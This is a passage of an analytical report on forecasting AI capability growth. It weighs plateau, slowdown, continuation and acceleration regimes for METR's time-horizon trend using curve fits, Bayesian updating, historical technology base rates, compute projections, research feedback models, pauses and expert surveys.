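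METR's later measurements allow a rough test of the single sigmoid. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, which this fit placed in June 2025. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at just under an hour. At the faster recent pace, the frontier would have reached roughly 100 minutes by June, so the sigmoid's ceiling was probably a little over three hours. In early 2026, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes. With the public tasks removed and errors in the task lengths corrected, METR's standard model gives 5 hours and 20 minutes, which is still above that ceiling. METR had changed its task suite in the meantime, so the comparison isn't exact, but the single sigmoid almost certainly levelled off too soon.

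In the two-technology model, time horizons stay close to METR's seven-month exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flatten. Starting from just under an hour in February 2025, doubling every seven months gives only about three hours a year later. Opus 4.6's measured horizon was nearly four times that, so both forecasts were too low well before they were due to diverge. The gap widened in May, when METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. METR has not endorsed a comparable horizon for the months after July, though its November update found some capabilities still improving exponentially.

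This is strong evidence against the fitted ceilings but only weak evidence against the plateau regime, because anybody can refit a sigmoid to the newer data and get a later inflection and a higher ceiling that match the past just as well. Plateau forecasts are testable only if the forecaster writes down the ceiling in advance. If the data keep exceeding these ceilings, the weight on a nearby plateau should shrink each time, even though distant plateaus remain possible.

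### Seeing a ceiling in advance

If growth is logistic, the early signs of a ceiling are faint. When the horizon has reached a fraction x of its ceiling, it lags behind the exponential with the same start by about −log2(1 − x) doublings. The lag is 0.15 doublings at 10% of the ceiling, 0.4 at 25%, and a full doubling at 50%. At a horizon of 16 hours, the lags for ceilings of 100 and 1,000 hours differ by less than a quarter of a doubling. In practice, a slightly longer doubling time in the exponential fit can absorb most of even that small lag.

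titotal ran into this with RE-Bench, the set of research tasks for which the AI 2027 modellers had assumed a ceiling. A fit that chose the ceiling from the data concluded that AI systems were already close to the maximum score. titotal did not believe it and took it as a sign that such fits are nearly useless before a curve has clearly passed its inflection.

Early epidemic data can fit both a slowdown and continued exponential growth. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a COVID-19 model, in which people can enter and leave confinement, to Spain's daily case counts up to 29 March 2020. The model fitted the past data well, but its 95% interval for active cases ranged from a flattening to exponential growth at a new rate. Confinement produced a peak for only 26% of the parameter values that fitted the data. The curve had already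 begun to bend, but in this model it bends at first whether the lockdown is strong enough to stop the epidemic or only slows it down.

Cases did peak around 18 April. That doesn't prove the 26% wrong, because Spain had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended.

Bad case counts were not the main cause of the uncertainty. In the preprint *Predictability* (2020), Castro and colleagues generated a complete set of noise-free artificial data from parameters under which confinement fails to control the epidemic, then fitted their model to the growing phase alone. The predicted futures still varied widely, and 3% of them had the epidemic under control. Adding more data points did not always narrow the range.

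Estimates improve once the turning point has passed. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, found that projections of an outbreak's final size stabilized when the data extended slightly beyond that point. The study also suggested using outside knowledge. Zika spreads through mosquitoes, which become scarce from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before May 2016, regardless of the case counts.

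Forecasters also make the opposite error. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* reports that early data may not show what type of growth an epidemic follows, and that models that assume exponential growth can greatly overestimate its final size. It adds that the alarming early estimates probably helped bring about the strong international response, which suggests that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts.

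AI progress is harder to forecast than an epidemic in one respect. An epidemic must end by the time it runs out of people to infect, so a modeller knows that a ceiling exists and roughly how high it can be. Nobody knows of a comparable limit for the time horizon, so forecasters have less reason to assume a plateau and less evidence for estimating its height.

### Bends in the scale

A curve can also bend because of the units it is measured in. In an October 2026 critique, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems. They don't dispute METR's exponential growth. The statistical model doesn't use release dates, so the trend over time comes purely from the data. But their critique makes it harder to infer a change of regime from a bend in the chart.

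Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between task difficulty and the logarithm of human completion time with a flexible curve shared by all the AI systems. Their method predicted success on tasks not used in the fit better than METR's did on all 12 measures. Horizon estimates changed most for systems in the range of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these new estimates fall outside METR's 95% interval. The two methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest systems.

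The flexible curve is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so if a system's ability improved at a constant rate, its time horizon would grow much faster through that range and then return to its earlier pace. On a chart of horizons, this would look like an acceleration followed by a slowdown. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability itself, rescaled to match METR's chart, the result was almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's trend may therefore track ability better than it tracks task length. This gives some support for using the trend to compare growth regimes, but it makes the conversion to hours less certain.

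The conversion matters most beyond the longest tasks in the suite, which take about 30 hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian, there is no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising with task length in the same way past that point. If it rises more slowly, steady improvement in ability will make horizon growth speed up, and if it rises faster, the same improvement will look like a slowdown. Forecasters should therefore decide whether "continuation" means steady growth in the horizon or in ability, because only the first directly gives a date for a milestone measured in hours.

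### What a year of new data can do

Bayes' rule shows how far a new measurement should move the weights. If regime i has weight wi and gives the new measurement a likelihood Li, its updated weight is

wi·Li/(w1·L1 + ... + wn·Ln).

With a horizon of 16 hours and a doubling time of 4 months, continuation predicts 3.0 doublings after 12 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the formula for acceleration gives 3.39. If the measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation s of half a doubling, the likelihood of measuring x doublings when a regime predicts m is proportional to exp(−(x − m)²/(2s²)).

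If the result falls exactly on the accelerating curve, the exponent for acceleration is zero and its likelihood is 1. The likelihood for continuation is exp(−0.385²/0.5), or 0.74. The result therefore favours acceleration by 1/0.74, or about 1.35 to 1, which shifts even odds to 57 to 43 for acceleration.

With four regimes that start at equal weights, the same measurement gives these results:

| Regime | Predicted doublings | Likelihood | Weight before | Weight after |
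|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration: each doubling 10% shorter | 3.39 | 1.00 | 25% | 44% |
| Continuation | 3.00 | 0.74 | 25% | 33% |
| Slowdown: each doubling 10% longer | 2.75 | 0.45 | 25% | 20% |
| Plateau at 160 hours | 2.23 | 0.07 | 25% | 3% |

Only the plateau loses much weight, and only because its ceiling is so near. A plateau at 1,600 hours predicts 2.90 doublings and would have kept a weight of 22%. As with the sigmoid forecasts, one year of strong growth rules out a low ceiling but is little evidence against a high one.

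METR describes its intervals as often a factor of two in each direction, so a reasonable standard deviation for the error of a single measurement is about half a doubling. But counting doublings takes two measurements, one at each end of the period. If their errors were independent, the combined error would be 0.7 doublings and the ratio would fall from 1.35 to 1.16. Using the same tasks for both measurements reduces the combined error, because some of the errors cancel.

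Other errors do not cancel, because they affect some systems more than others. METR found that errors in the task lengths had little effect on the 50% horizons of systems before Claude Opus 4.5, but correcting them would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by about 36% in the standard model. That is 0.65 doublings, well over the 0.39 doublings that separate acceleration from continuation after a year. METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain, but a correction like this could still erase an apparent acceleration or create one.

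In theory, waiting longer makes it much easier to tell which regime holds. The next table gives the odds in favour of the true regime when the measurement falls exactly on that regime's curve.

| Months since the start | Acceleration against continuation | Slowdown against continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.35 to 1 | 1.13 to 1 |
| 18 | 16 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 24 | about 2 million to 1 | 10 to 1 |

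A slowdown takes longer to recognise than an acceleration of the same strength, because each longer doubling also delays the next one. The huge number for acceleration at 24 months should not be taken literally, because it assumes that the initial doubling time is known exactly, that one of the two formulas is right, and that the horizon remains measurable. After 12 months the horizon would already be 128 hours under continuation and 167 under acceleration, while METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours when Opus 4.6 was tested. By the time the two curves differ clearly, both would be far outside the range in which half a doubling is a realistic error.

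### Observations that would separate the regimes sooner

More precise measurements would shorten the wait. Halving the error to a quarter of a doubling raises the one-year ratio from 1.35 to about 3.3, because the exponent depends on the square of the error. To achieve this, METR would need many more long tasks, with lengths measured by timing people. Rerunning older systems on the new tasks and analysing all the systems in the same way would also help, because otherwise a change in the task suite could be mistaken for a change in the growth rate.

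The AI Futures Project argues for acceleration on the grounds that going from long tasks to even longer ones takes few new skills. If so, a 100-hour task should be only slightly harder for AI systems than a 30-hour task. Researchers can check this with item-response models by comparing how existing systems of different strengths perform on both. If difficulty barely rises between those lengths, that would favour acceleration in the horizon even if ability kept improving at a constant rate. If difficulty keeps rising as it does for shorter tasks, this reason for expecting acceleration would be much weaker.

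The two-technology model also implies a limit for systems with their reasoning switched off. It puts the base model's inflection in November 2024, when base capability should have been at half its ceiling, so the horizon without reasoning can at most double from its level then, even in much newer systems. A current system that went well above that limit with reasoning off would refute the published fit. If gains without reasoning had stopped, the model would deserve more weight, although companies may simply have put less effort into systems that do not reason.

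Forecasters can also learn more from each new release if they publish every regime's predictions beforehand, with a doubling time, a ceiling where there is one, and an error range. Moss's four shapes and the sigmoids of Ge and colleagues are specific enough to score this way. Evidence about causes, such as how fast computing power is growing or what share of the research is done by AI systems, may reveal a change of regime before it shows in the horizon.

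## Weights from constraints, feedback and the record of past trends

When the fitted curves cannot distinguish the regimes, a forecaster can still start from a base rate for how often trends in other technologies have sped up or slowed down. The forecaster can then adjust the weights using evidence about causes, such as the supply of computing power or the amount of research that AI systems do themselves.

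### How far past trends strayed

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, tested exponential trends on the unit costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and milk. At each point in each record, they used only the previous five years of data and extended the average yearly change up to 20 years ahead. They compared the resulting forecasts, more than 6,000 in all, with the actual costs.

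In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up over time. If a forecaster estimates the constant from m years of data and looks τ years ahead, the mean squared error is roughly

K²·(τ + τ²/m),

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock. The first term comes from shocks that have yet to happen, and the second from the error in the estimated trend. The actual errors grew with τ much as the formula predicts. They were too large, however, until Farmer and Lafond let part of each year's shock carry over into the next.

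Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks in the trends separately, but their forecast errors include the breaks that occurred, so the formula can supply a starting weight for a slowdown. METR's record of time horizons covers about seven years, so for a forecast four years ahead τ + τ²/m is 6.3, and the typical error is 2.5 yearly shocks. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, and for the fastest a typical shock was about three-quarters of a year's progress. A forecaster would then expect four years' worth of progress, give or take 1.9 years' worth, or 2.4 if shocks carry over from one year to the next.

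The chance that progress averages less than half its usual pace over the four years is then 16%, or 22% with the carry-over. Because the formula is symmetric, progress is equally likely to average more than one and a half times its usual pace. Rounding gives starting weights of 20% for slowdown and plateau together, 60% for continuation and 20% for acceleration.

These weights depend heavily on the size of the shocks. If the yearly shocks to the time horizon are half as large, the 22% falls to 7%. Farmer and Lafond also studied costs rather than capabilities. They dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because the full records showed no statistically significant improvement. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop, so the sample probably contains too few trends that stalled. At long range, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although the difference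 was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead. The shortage of stalled trends and the slower long-range progress both favour giving slowdown a little more weight than acceleration.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) ran similar tests of six formulas on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production rises, predicted best. Moore's law, under which costs fall exponentially with time, was nearly as accurate. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but predicted badly. For the other five, the square root of the error on a logarithmic scale grew by about 0.025 for each extra year of forecast. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between these formulas, so a forecaster's choice of technologies to compare with AI matters more than their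 choice of formula.

Wright's and Moore's laws performed so similarly because production usually grows exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) reports that when Moore's law predicts too much or too little, Wright's law usually makes an error of similar size in the same direction. As long as production grows exponentially, nobody can tell whether time or production is responsible for the improvement. AI forecasters face the same difficulty with compute, which has grown exponentially alongside the time horizon, so a trend in time and a trend in compute are not two independent reasons to expect continuation.

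### Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule of succession gives a base rate even without data on other technologies. If an event has happened S times in n trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next trial at (S+1)/(n+2). Suppose each year of METR's record is a trial and the event is a break in the trend. After seven years without a break, the chance of one in the next year is 1/9, so the chance of another unbroken year is 8/9. If that year passes without a break, the chance for the following year is 9/10, and so on. The chance of four more unbroken years is

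8/9 × 9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 = 8/12,

or about 67%. The general formula for k more years is (n+1)/(n+k+1).

The remaining 33% covers breaks in both directions, so the forecaster still has to divide it between acceleration, slowdown and plateau. The weight on continuation also shrinks over longer forecast periods. It is 8/28, or 29%, over 20 years, and it approaches zero as the period grows.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, point out that the answer depends on the length of a trial. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the record contains 84 trials, and the chance of 48 more without a break is 85/133, or 64%. The reason is that Laplace's rule starts from a 50% chance of a break in the very first trial, whether that trial lasts a month or a decade. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that gives the same answer in any unit of time. If there have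 been S breaks in T years, the chance of none in the next t years is

(T/(T+t))^(S+1).

For seven years without a break, this gives 7/11, also 64%. If the forecaster chose to start the record at a break, that break doesn't count towards S.

The choice of record matters much more here than the correction, which makes little difference. The table shows the formula's results for the time horizon and for the compute used to train the largest AI models. Epoch AI found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before deep learning took off around 2010, and about every six months from then until its data ended in 2022.

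| Record | Breaks counted | Chance of four more years without a break |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, 2019 to 2026 | 0 | 64% |
| The same, with the faster growth since 2024 counted as a break | 1 | 40% |
| Training compute, 2010 to 2022 | 0 | 75% |
| Training compute, 1952 to 2022 | 1 | 89% |

All four records are defensible, and they give chances from 40% to 89%. The second row shows how much the estimate depends on whether the faster pace since 2024 is a real change in the trend, which is unsettled. If it is, the trend is less stable than it looks, and a forecaster should expect another change sooner.

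Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains Tom Davidson's method for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which suggests two further adjustments. Davidson replaces Laplace's initial 50% with a figure based on comparable cases. If a forecaster starts from a 10% chance of a break in the first year, seven unbroken years raise the chance of four more to 16/20, or 80%. Davidson also lets a trial be a fixed percentage increase in compute or research effort instead of a calendar year. This choice changed his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% with calendar years to 8% with research effort and 15% with compute.

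The same choice arises for trend breaks. If trends break because compute becomes harder to obtain with every doubling, the relevant record is the number of doublings rather than years. If compute doubles as many times in the next four years as it did in the last seven, the chance of an unbroken trend is 7/14, or 50%. To choose between counting years and counting doublings, a forecaster needs a view about what drives progress.

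### When compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues offer such a view in their model, where the time horizon grows in proportion to research compute. They assume that compute is the only limit on finding better algorithms, that training and experiments take constant shares of research compute, and that the relationship between compute and the horizon from 2019 to 2025 stays the same afterwards.

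They estimate that 1% more training compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45% if the algorithms stay the same. Extra experiments also improve the algorithms, which nearly doubles the effect, so doubling research compute eventually produces about 0.9 doublings of the horizon.

Under OpenAI's compute projection, the delay for one-month tasks is seven years at 80% reliability and four at 50%. The 80% horizon is always shorter, so it needs more doublings to reach one month when compute growth slows.

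Whitfill and colleagues also tested how much two of their assumptions affect the result. If human researchers contribute to algorithmic progress and their numbers keep growing, halving the growth of compute cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, a small change. There are also signs in their data on model families that returns to compute diminish as models get larger. Allowing for this raised the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven. The main forecast therefore understates the delay if returns diminish, and it doesn't apply if AI researchers can speed up progress without more compute.

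These delays are not probabilities, so to weight this kind of slowdown, a forecaster has to estimate how likely compute growth is to slow as projected, and how likely the horizon's growth is to slow if it does. Multiplying estimates of 70% and 80%, for example, gives a weight of 56%.

OpenAI's projection dates from September 2025, and a forecaster should replace it with later and larger spending plans. In the model, the effect of a larger plan depends on how it spreads compute over time. If a company doubles its planned compute for every future year, the growth rate stays the same apart from a single jump. The jump eventually adds about 0.9 doublings of the horizon, or seven months of progress when the doubling time is eight months. A plan that keeps compute growing at the old rate for longer has a much greater effect. If the doubling time would otherwise rise from four months to eight, each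 extra year of fast growth brings every later milestone forward by a year. A plan that moves spending from 2029 to 2027 could have the opposite effect, because growth would then slow earlier.

Nobody knows when the growth of compute will slow, so it makes sense for a forecast to use a range of dates. Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla did this in Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* (2022). They argued that spending on compute could not grow much faster than the economy for many years, so the six-month doubling time would eventually return to something like the older 20 months. The fast trend lasted about eight more years in their pessimistic scenario (weighted 75%), 12 in the middle one (20%) and 18 in the optimistic one (5%). They combined the scenarios into one distribution of dates and simulated 10,000 paths, with growth in each slowing gradually around a date drawn from that distribution.

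The resulting forecast for 2030 had a median of about 5 × 10^28 operations for the largest training run. The range extended to about 90 times below the median but only six times above it, because a break in this model can only slow growth. Besiroglu and colleagues called the result a projection rather than a prediction, and their weights were best guesses. The method is still useful for forecasting AI capabilities, because a forecaster who is confident that growth will slow, but unsure when, can put most of the weight on slowdown and draw the date at random.

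### Before 2030 or much later

According to a common argument based on limits on compute, a major AI milestone will probably arrive either before about 2030 or much later. The inputs to AI research are growing too fast for that growth to last long. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that the world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Four more years of such growth in chips would multiply the supply nearly 120-fold. Limits on electricity, capital or the size of the economy could prevent that. If inputs then grow more slowly, each later year brings less progress and therefore a smaller chance of reaching the milestone.

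The argument holds only if the forecaster is unsure how capable an AI system must be to reach the milestone. Suppose the time horizon is 16 hours in May 2026 and doubles every four months until January 2029, then every 12 months. Suppose also that the required horizon is equally likely to be any of ten levels, each double the last, from 512 hours (about three working months) to 262,144 hours (about 130 working years).

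| | Growth slows in January 2029 | Growth continues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival by January 2029 | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of arrival per year after that | 10 percentage points | 30 percentage points |
| Date by which the chance reaches 50% | January 2030 | May 2029 |
| Date by which the chance reaches 90% | January 2034 | September 2030 |

The slowdown delays the median by eight months but the 90% date by more than three years, so reporting only the median would hide most of its effect.

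This distribution is high before 2029 and has a long, low tail afterwards. It lacks the second peak that people often picture, which would require a reason for arrival to become more likely again after the slowdown, such as a new method that takes years to develop.

A mixture can also have two peaks when the regimes give widely separated dates for the same milestone. In the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, one-month tasks at 50% reliability arrive in 2029 if the trend continues and in 2033 if compute growth slows. If the regimes have equal weights and their forecasts are bell curves of the same width, the mixture has two peaks only when the centres are more than two standard deviations apart. The centres here are four years apart, so each curve's standard deviation must be less than two years. If the dates are more uncertain than that, the peaks merge into one broad peak.

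The argument is also weaker for easy milestones, because AI systems will reach them before growth has time to slow down. It could fail for difficult ones too. Cunningham and colleagues note that more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, so the inputs might keep growing for longer than past experience suggests. If AI systems can do enough of the research themselves, progress might accelerate even with fixed inputs.

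### Feedback from AI research

Cunningham and colleagues call this possibility a self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers find better algorithms. Economists measure each step in this loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the previous one rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop, with an adjustment for how much harder or easier new ideas become to find, gives the strength of the loop. If the strength is greater than one, progress speeds up even when the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. If it is less than one, progress eventually slows unless those inputs keep growing.

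Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the feedback using the Epoch Capabilities Index. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. That puts the strength at about 0.6, below the threshold of 1, although they see signs that it is rising. They call the calculation rough. It relies on reported productivity gains, and companies don't publish how much they spend running AI systems for research.

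Feedback with a strength of 0.6 still speeds up progress. In the same model, if the strength L stays constant for long enough, feedback multiplies the growth that comes from people and compute by 1/(1 − L), which is 2.5 at 0.6 and 5 at 0.8. If L rose from 0.6 to 0.8, the pace of progress would eventually double without becoming self-sustaining. The doubling time would shrink during that rise, so the finding that feedback is below the threshold does not rule out a period of acceleration.

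The 2026 figures from AI companies fit this picture but don't show how strong the loop is. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on short research tasks between March and October, but that doesn't measure how many more useful discoveries the company made. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution, is closer to what a forecaster needs. The pace could have doubled because L rose from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, which would raise the multiplier from 1.25 to 2.5. METR's finding is good evidence of recent acceleration, but it does not establish that L has passed one.

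Cunningham and colleagues also explain why an acceleration might be short. AI systems may improve some parts of model training much faster than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient. The total cost falls only by about half, because the other process has not changed. Growth speeds up, then stalls until AI can help with the remaining process. AI might also become much better at optimising algorithms without improving equally at other work. A forecaster should give acceleration less weight when the milestone is a broad economic one than when it is automated AI research.

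The outlook changes if AI systems can replace human researchers entirely. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, simulate what happens after that point. They write r for the returns to software research, which play the same role in their model as the strength of the loop. Each doubling of software quality takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the previous one, where p is a positive number that reflects how much researchers get in each other's way. If r is greater than one, the exponent is negative and the doublings get shorter. Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and think there is about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after full automation.

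Their median is twice the 0.6 that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, but the figures are compatible because one describes AI systems that help people with research and the other, systems that need no people. In both models, feedback should strengthen as AI takes over more of the work.

Davidson and Houlden also assume a ceiling on software efficiency, which can improve by a factor of between a million and 10^16 after full automation. In their model, r falls with every doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling. They estimate a 60% chance that more than three years of progress fits into one year, but only a 20% chance that more than ten years does. They describe much of this as guesswork, especially the height of the ceiling. Because of the ceiling, a component built on their model should speed up and then slow down, unlike the formulas that run to infinity.

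Their 60% applies only if full automation happens and nobody interrupts the research afterwards, so it is not itself a weight for acceleration. If a forecaster thinks full automation by 2030 has a 40% chance, and that the research would then have an 80% chance of continuing uninterrupted, the weight from this route is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 19%. The forecaster can then add some weight for weaker acceleration before full automation.

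### Deliberate pauses

Davidson and Houlden explicitly leave out pauses to understand new developments, make systems safe or assess legal risks, and the AI 2027 model leaves out deliberate slowdowns. These omissions are reasonable for studying what the technology could do, but AI companies paused some of their own training in 2026, so a forecaster of actual dates should give pauses some weight. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that politics and regulation could slow deployment substantially even if the technical conditions for acceleration hold.

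Short pauses make little difference to a growth curve. If the horizon doubles every four months, a two-week pause that stops all progress reduces growth by about a ninth of a doubling, much less than the error in a single measurement. The reduction is probably smaller in practice, because researchers can work on other things while a training run is on hold. To halve progress over a year, companies would have to stop for six months in total. A forecaster can account for short pauses by widening the range of dates in the continuation component, and should reserve the slowdown regime for long or repeated pauses.

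A pause is more likely under acceleration than under a plateau, because companies and governments are more likely to stop when AI systems are improving quickly or behaving dangerously. If the forecaster gives every regime the same chance of a pause, the mixture will give too much weight to uninterrupted acceleration. The forecaster can avoid this by splitting the acceleration regime in two, one part with a pause and one without. For example, a 30% weight on acceleration with a one-in-three chance of a long pause would become 20% for uninterrupted acceleration and 10% for acceleration with a long pause.

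A pause at one company may also have little effect on the frontier if competitors continue. The forecaster should therefore decide whether the forecast is about when a particular company reaches the milestone or when any company first does. Delaying the second kind of milestone requires a pause at all the leading companies, which is much harder to arrange.

### Counting each cause once

Many of these arguments overlap, so a forecaster cannot simply add up the weights. The 20% starting weight for slowdown already reflects technologies whose inputs stopped growing. A forecaster who adds another 30% because compute will become scarce counts some of the same cases twice.

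The forecaster should instead convert the starting weight to odds and update them on the new evidence. A 20% weight on slowdown means odds of 1 to 4. If the forecaster thinks the present spending plans are three times as likely if growth slows as if it doesn't, the odds become 3 to 4, and the weight rises to 43%. The factor of three is a judgement, but stating it separately lets other people replace it with their own.

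Feedback creates a similar problem because AI systems already help with research, so the present doubling time includes their contribution. If L is 0.6, the multiplier of 2.5 is already in the measured trend. A forecaster who starts from a recent doubling time of four months and multiplies the pace by 2.5 counts the same help twice. The acceleration component should include only the change from now on. If L rises to 0.8, the multiplier becomes 5, and the extra speed-up is 5/2.5, or a factor of two.

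Compute can also affect a forecast in more than one way, which creates a risk of double counting. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, slower compute growth already reduces algorithmic progress, because researchers run fewer experiments. Adding a separate slowdown in algorithms for the same reason would exaggerate the delay. Similarly, a company's spending plan already includes the revenue it expects from better AI. Adding compute for higher revenue makes sense only if the forecaster expects revenue to exceed the plan.

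## Weights from surveys of experts and forecasters

Base rates and causal arguments leave wide ranges for the weights, so forecasters also ask other people what they expect. The answers depend partly on how the question divides possible futures into categories. Some institutions that write AI scenarios object to assigning them probabilities.

### Scenarios without probabilities

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four paths for AI progress, which correspond to plateau, slowdown, continuation and acceleration. On the acceleration path, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, as in the AI 2027 model. Hobbs and colleagues consider all four paths plausible but give none a probability, because they think the future is too uncertain for accurate likelihoods. The experts they consulted expected 2030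 performance in line with the slowdown and continuation paths, although all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Their views roughly favour these two middle paths but don't provide the numerical weights a mixture needs.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios that follow three trajectories of AI progress. Progress slows in two scenarios, continues in two and takes off in one. Scenarios on the same trajectory differ in other respects, such as how widely people use AI and how many jobs it displaces. The office said that estimating the scenarios' likelihoods was outside the scope of the work.

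Neither set would work as the regimes of a mixture without changes. The UK scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and the office expects the real future to include elements of each. Hobbs and colleagues say their paths don't cover every possibility, and that progress could, for example, continue until 2027 and then level off. Their stalled path also keeps AI at about the level of October 2025, when their evidence ends, and METR's later measurements suggest that AI systems have already passed that level. Any weight on a plateau has to refer to a ceiling that AI has not yet reached.

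The planners base their case against weights on a distinction between risk and deep uncertainty. Under deep uncertainty, nobody knows even the range of possible outcomes, and the Government Office for Science argues that more data or calculation cannot resolve it. Officials can use the scenarios for stress-testing, such as asking whether a retraining scheme would still work if AI advanced rapidly, without knowing how likely that is. Publishing a probability might also lead departments to prepare only for the most likely scenario.

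Climate researchers had the same dispute after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios for greenhouse-gas emissions in 2000 without assigning them probabilities. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers cannot judge how serious a danger is without some idea of its likelihood. He argued that if experts withhold probabilities, users will make up their own, perhaps by treating all the scenarios as equally likely. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, which have no measurable frequencies like those in the natural sciences. They feared that experts' guesses would be mistaken for knowledge. In 2008 Granger Morgan and David Keith went further than Schneider and criticised the detailed storylines themselves. They argued that a vivid story makes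 a future seem more likely because it is easier to imagine, even though every added detail makes it less likely. Readers may also overlook futures that nobody has described.

Schneider's point applies to the AI scenarios. A reader who treats the scenarios in each set as equally likely would give acceleration 25% under the OECD's four and 20% under the UK's five. The same reader would give a plateau 25% under the OECD set but zero under the UK set, because AI keeps improving in every UK scenario. Leaving a scenario out therefore gives it zero weight, even if that was not intended.

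Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that such probabilities are judgements, but planners make those judgements anyway when they spend money. Suppose a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent £20 million of damage if AI took off, but would do nothing otherwise. It is worth buying if the probability of a take-off is above 5%. An official who turns it down on grounds of cost is acting as if the probability were lower. The official only needs to judge whether the probability is above 5%, not estimate it precisely. Choosing between precautions requires at least this kind of judgement, although stress-testing does not.

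### What the 2026 survey asked

The most detailed published weights come from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. Karger and colleagues usually combine the company employees and policy researchers into one group of 52 "AI experts".

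They described three scenarios for what AI systems can do by the end of 2030:

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It can write literature reviews as well as a good doctoral student and do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate: AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robo-taxis can drive wherever people can.
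- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counts only if an AI system is as cheap and reliable as a person, but the system need not have been adopted. The respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best overall match for the state of AI. This wording solves two of the problems with the official scenarios. It makes the scenarios mutually exclusive, because the panel has to choose one, and it makes them cover every outcome, because the panel has to choose the nearest even if none fits well.

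| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The groups' averages are close, but individuals differ widely. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario less than about 17%, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. For the rapid scenario, the corresponding figures were 7% and 20%. A forecaster who adopts the economists' average is therefore using compromise weights that many of them would reject.

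The sample may also be unrepresentative. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 of them (3%) finished the survey, which took about eight hours on average. They kept 121 after checking qualifications. Adjusting the economists' answers for years of experience and continent changed the results little, but it could not correct for interest in the subject. Economists who expect AI to matter may be more willing to spend eight hours on the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the well-known group that included Nobel laureates.

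The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys a large group of experts every month, ran a shorter version of the survey in February 2026 with the same three scenarios. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey, and its median AI expert gave it 23% instead of 15%. The public's median hardly differed. LEAP's responses came from different people and, on average, at a later date. Karger and colleagues mention both as possible explanations, so the comparison cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. Until somebody asks the same people twice, a forecaster might reasonably use anything from 10% to 20% for the rapid scenario.

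### Scenario labels and growth regimes

The economists' 39%, 47% and 14% apply to scenarios that describe levels of ability in 2030. A growth regime describes how the pace changes, so these percentages are not weights on slowdown, continuation and acceleration.

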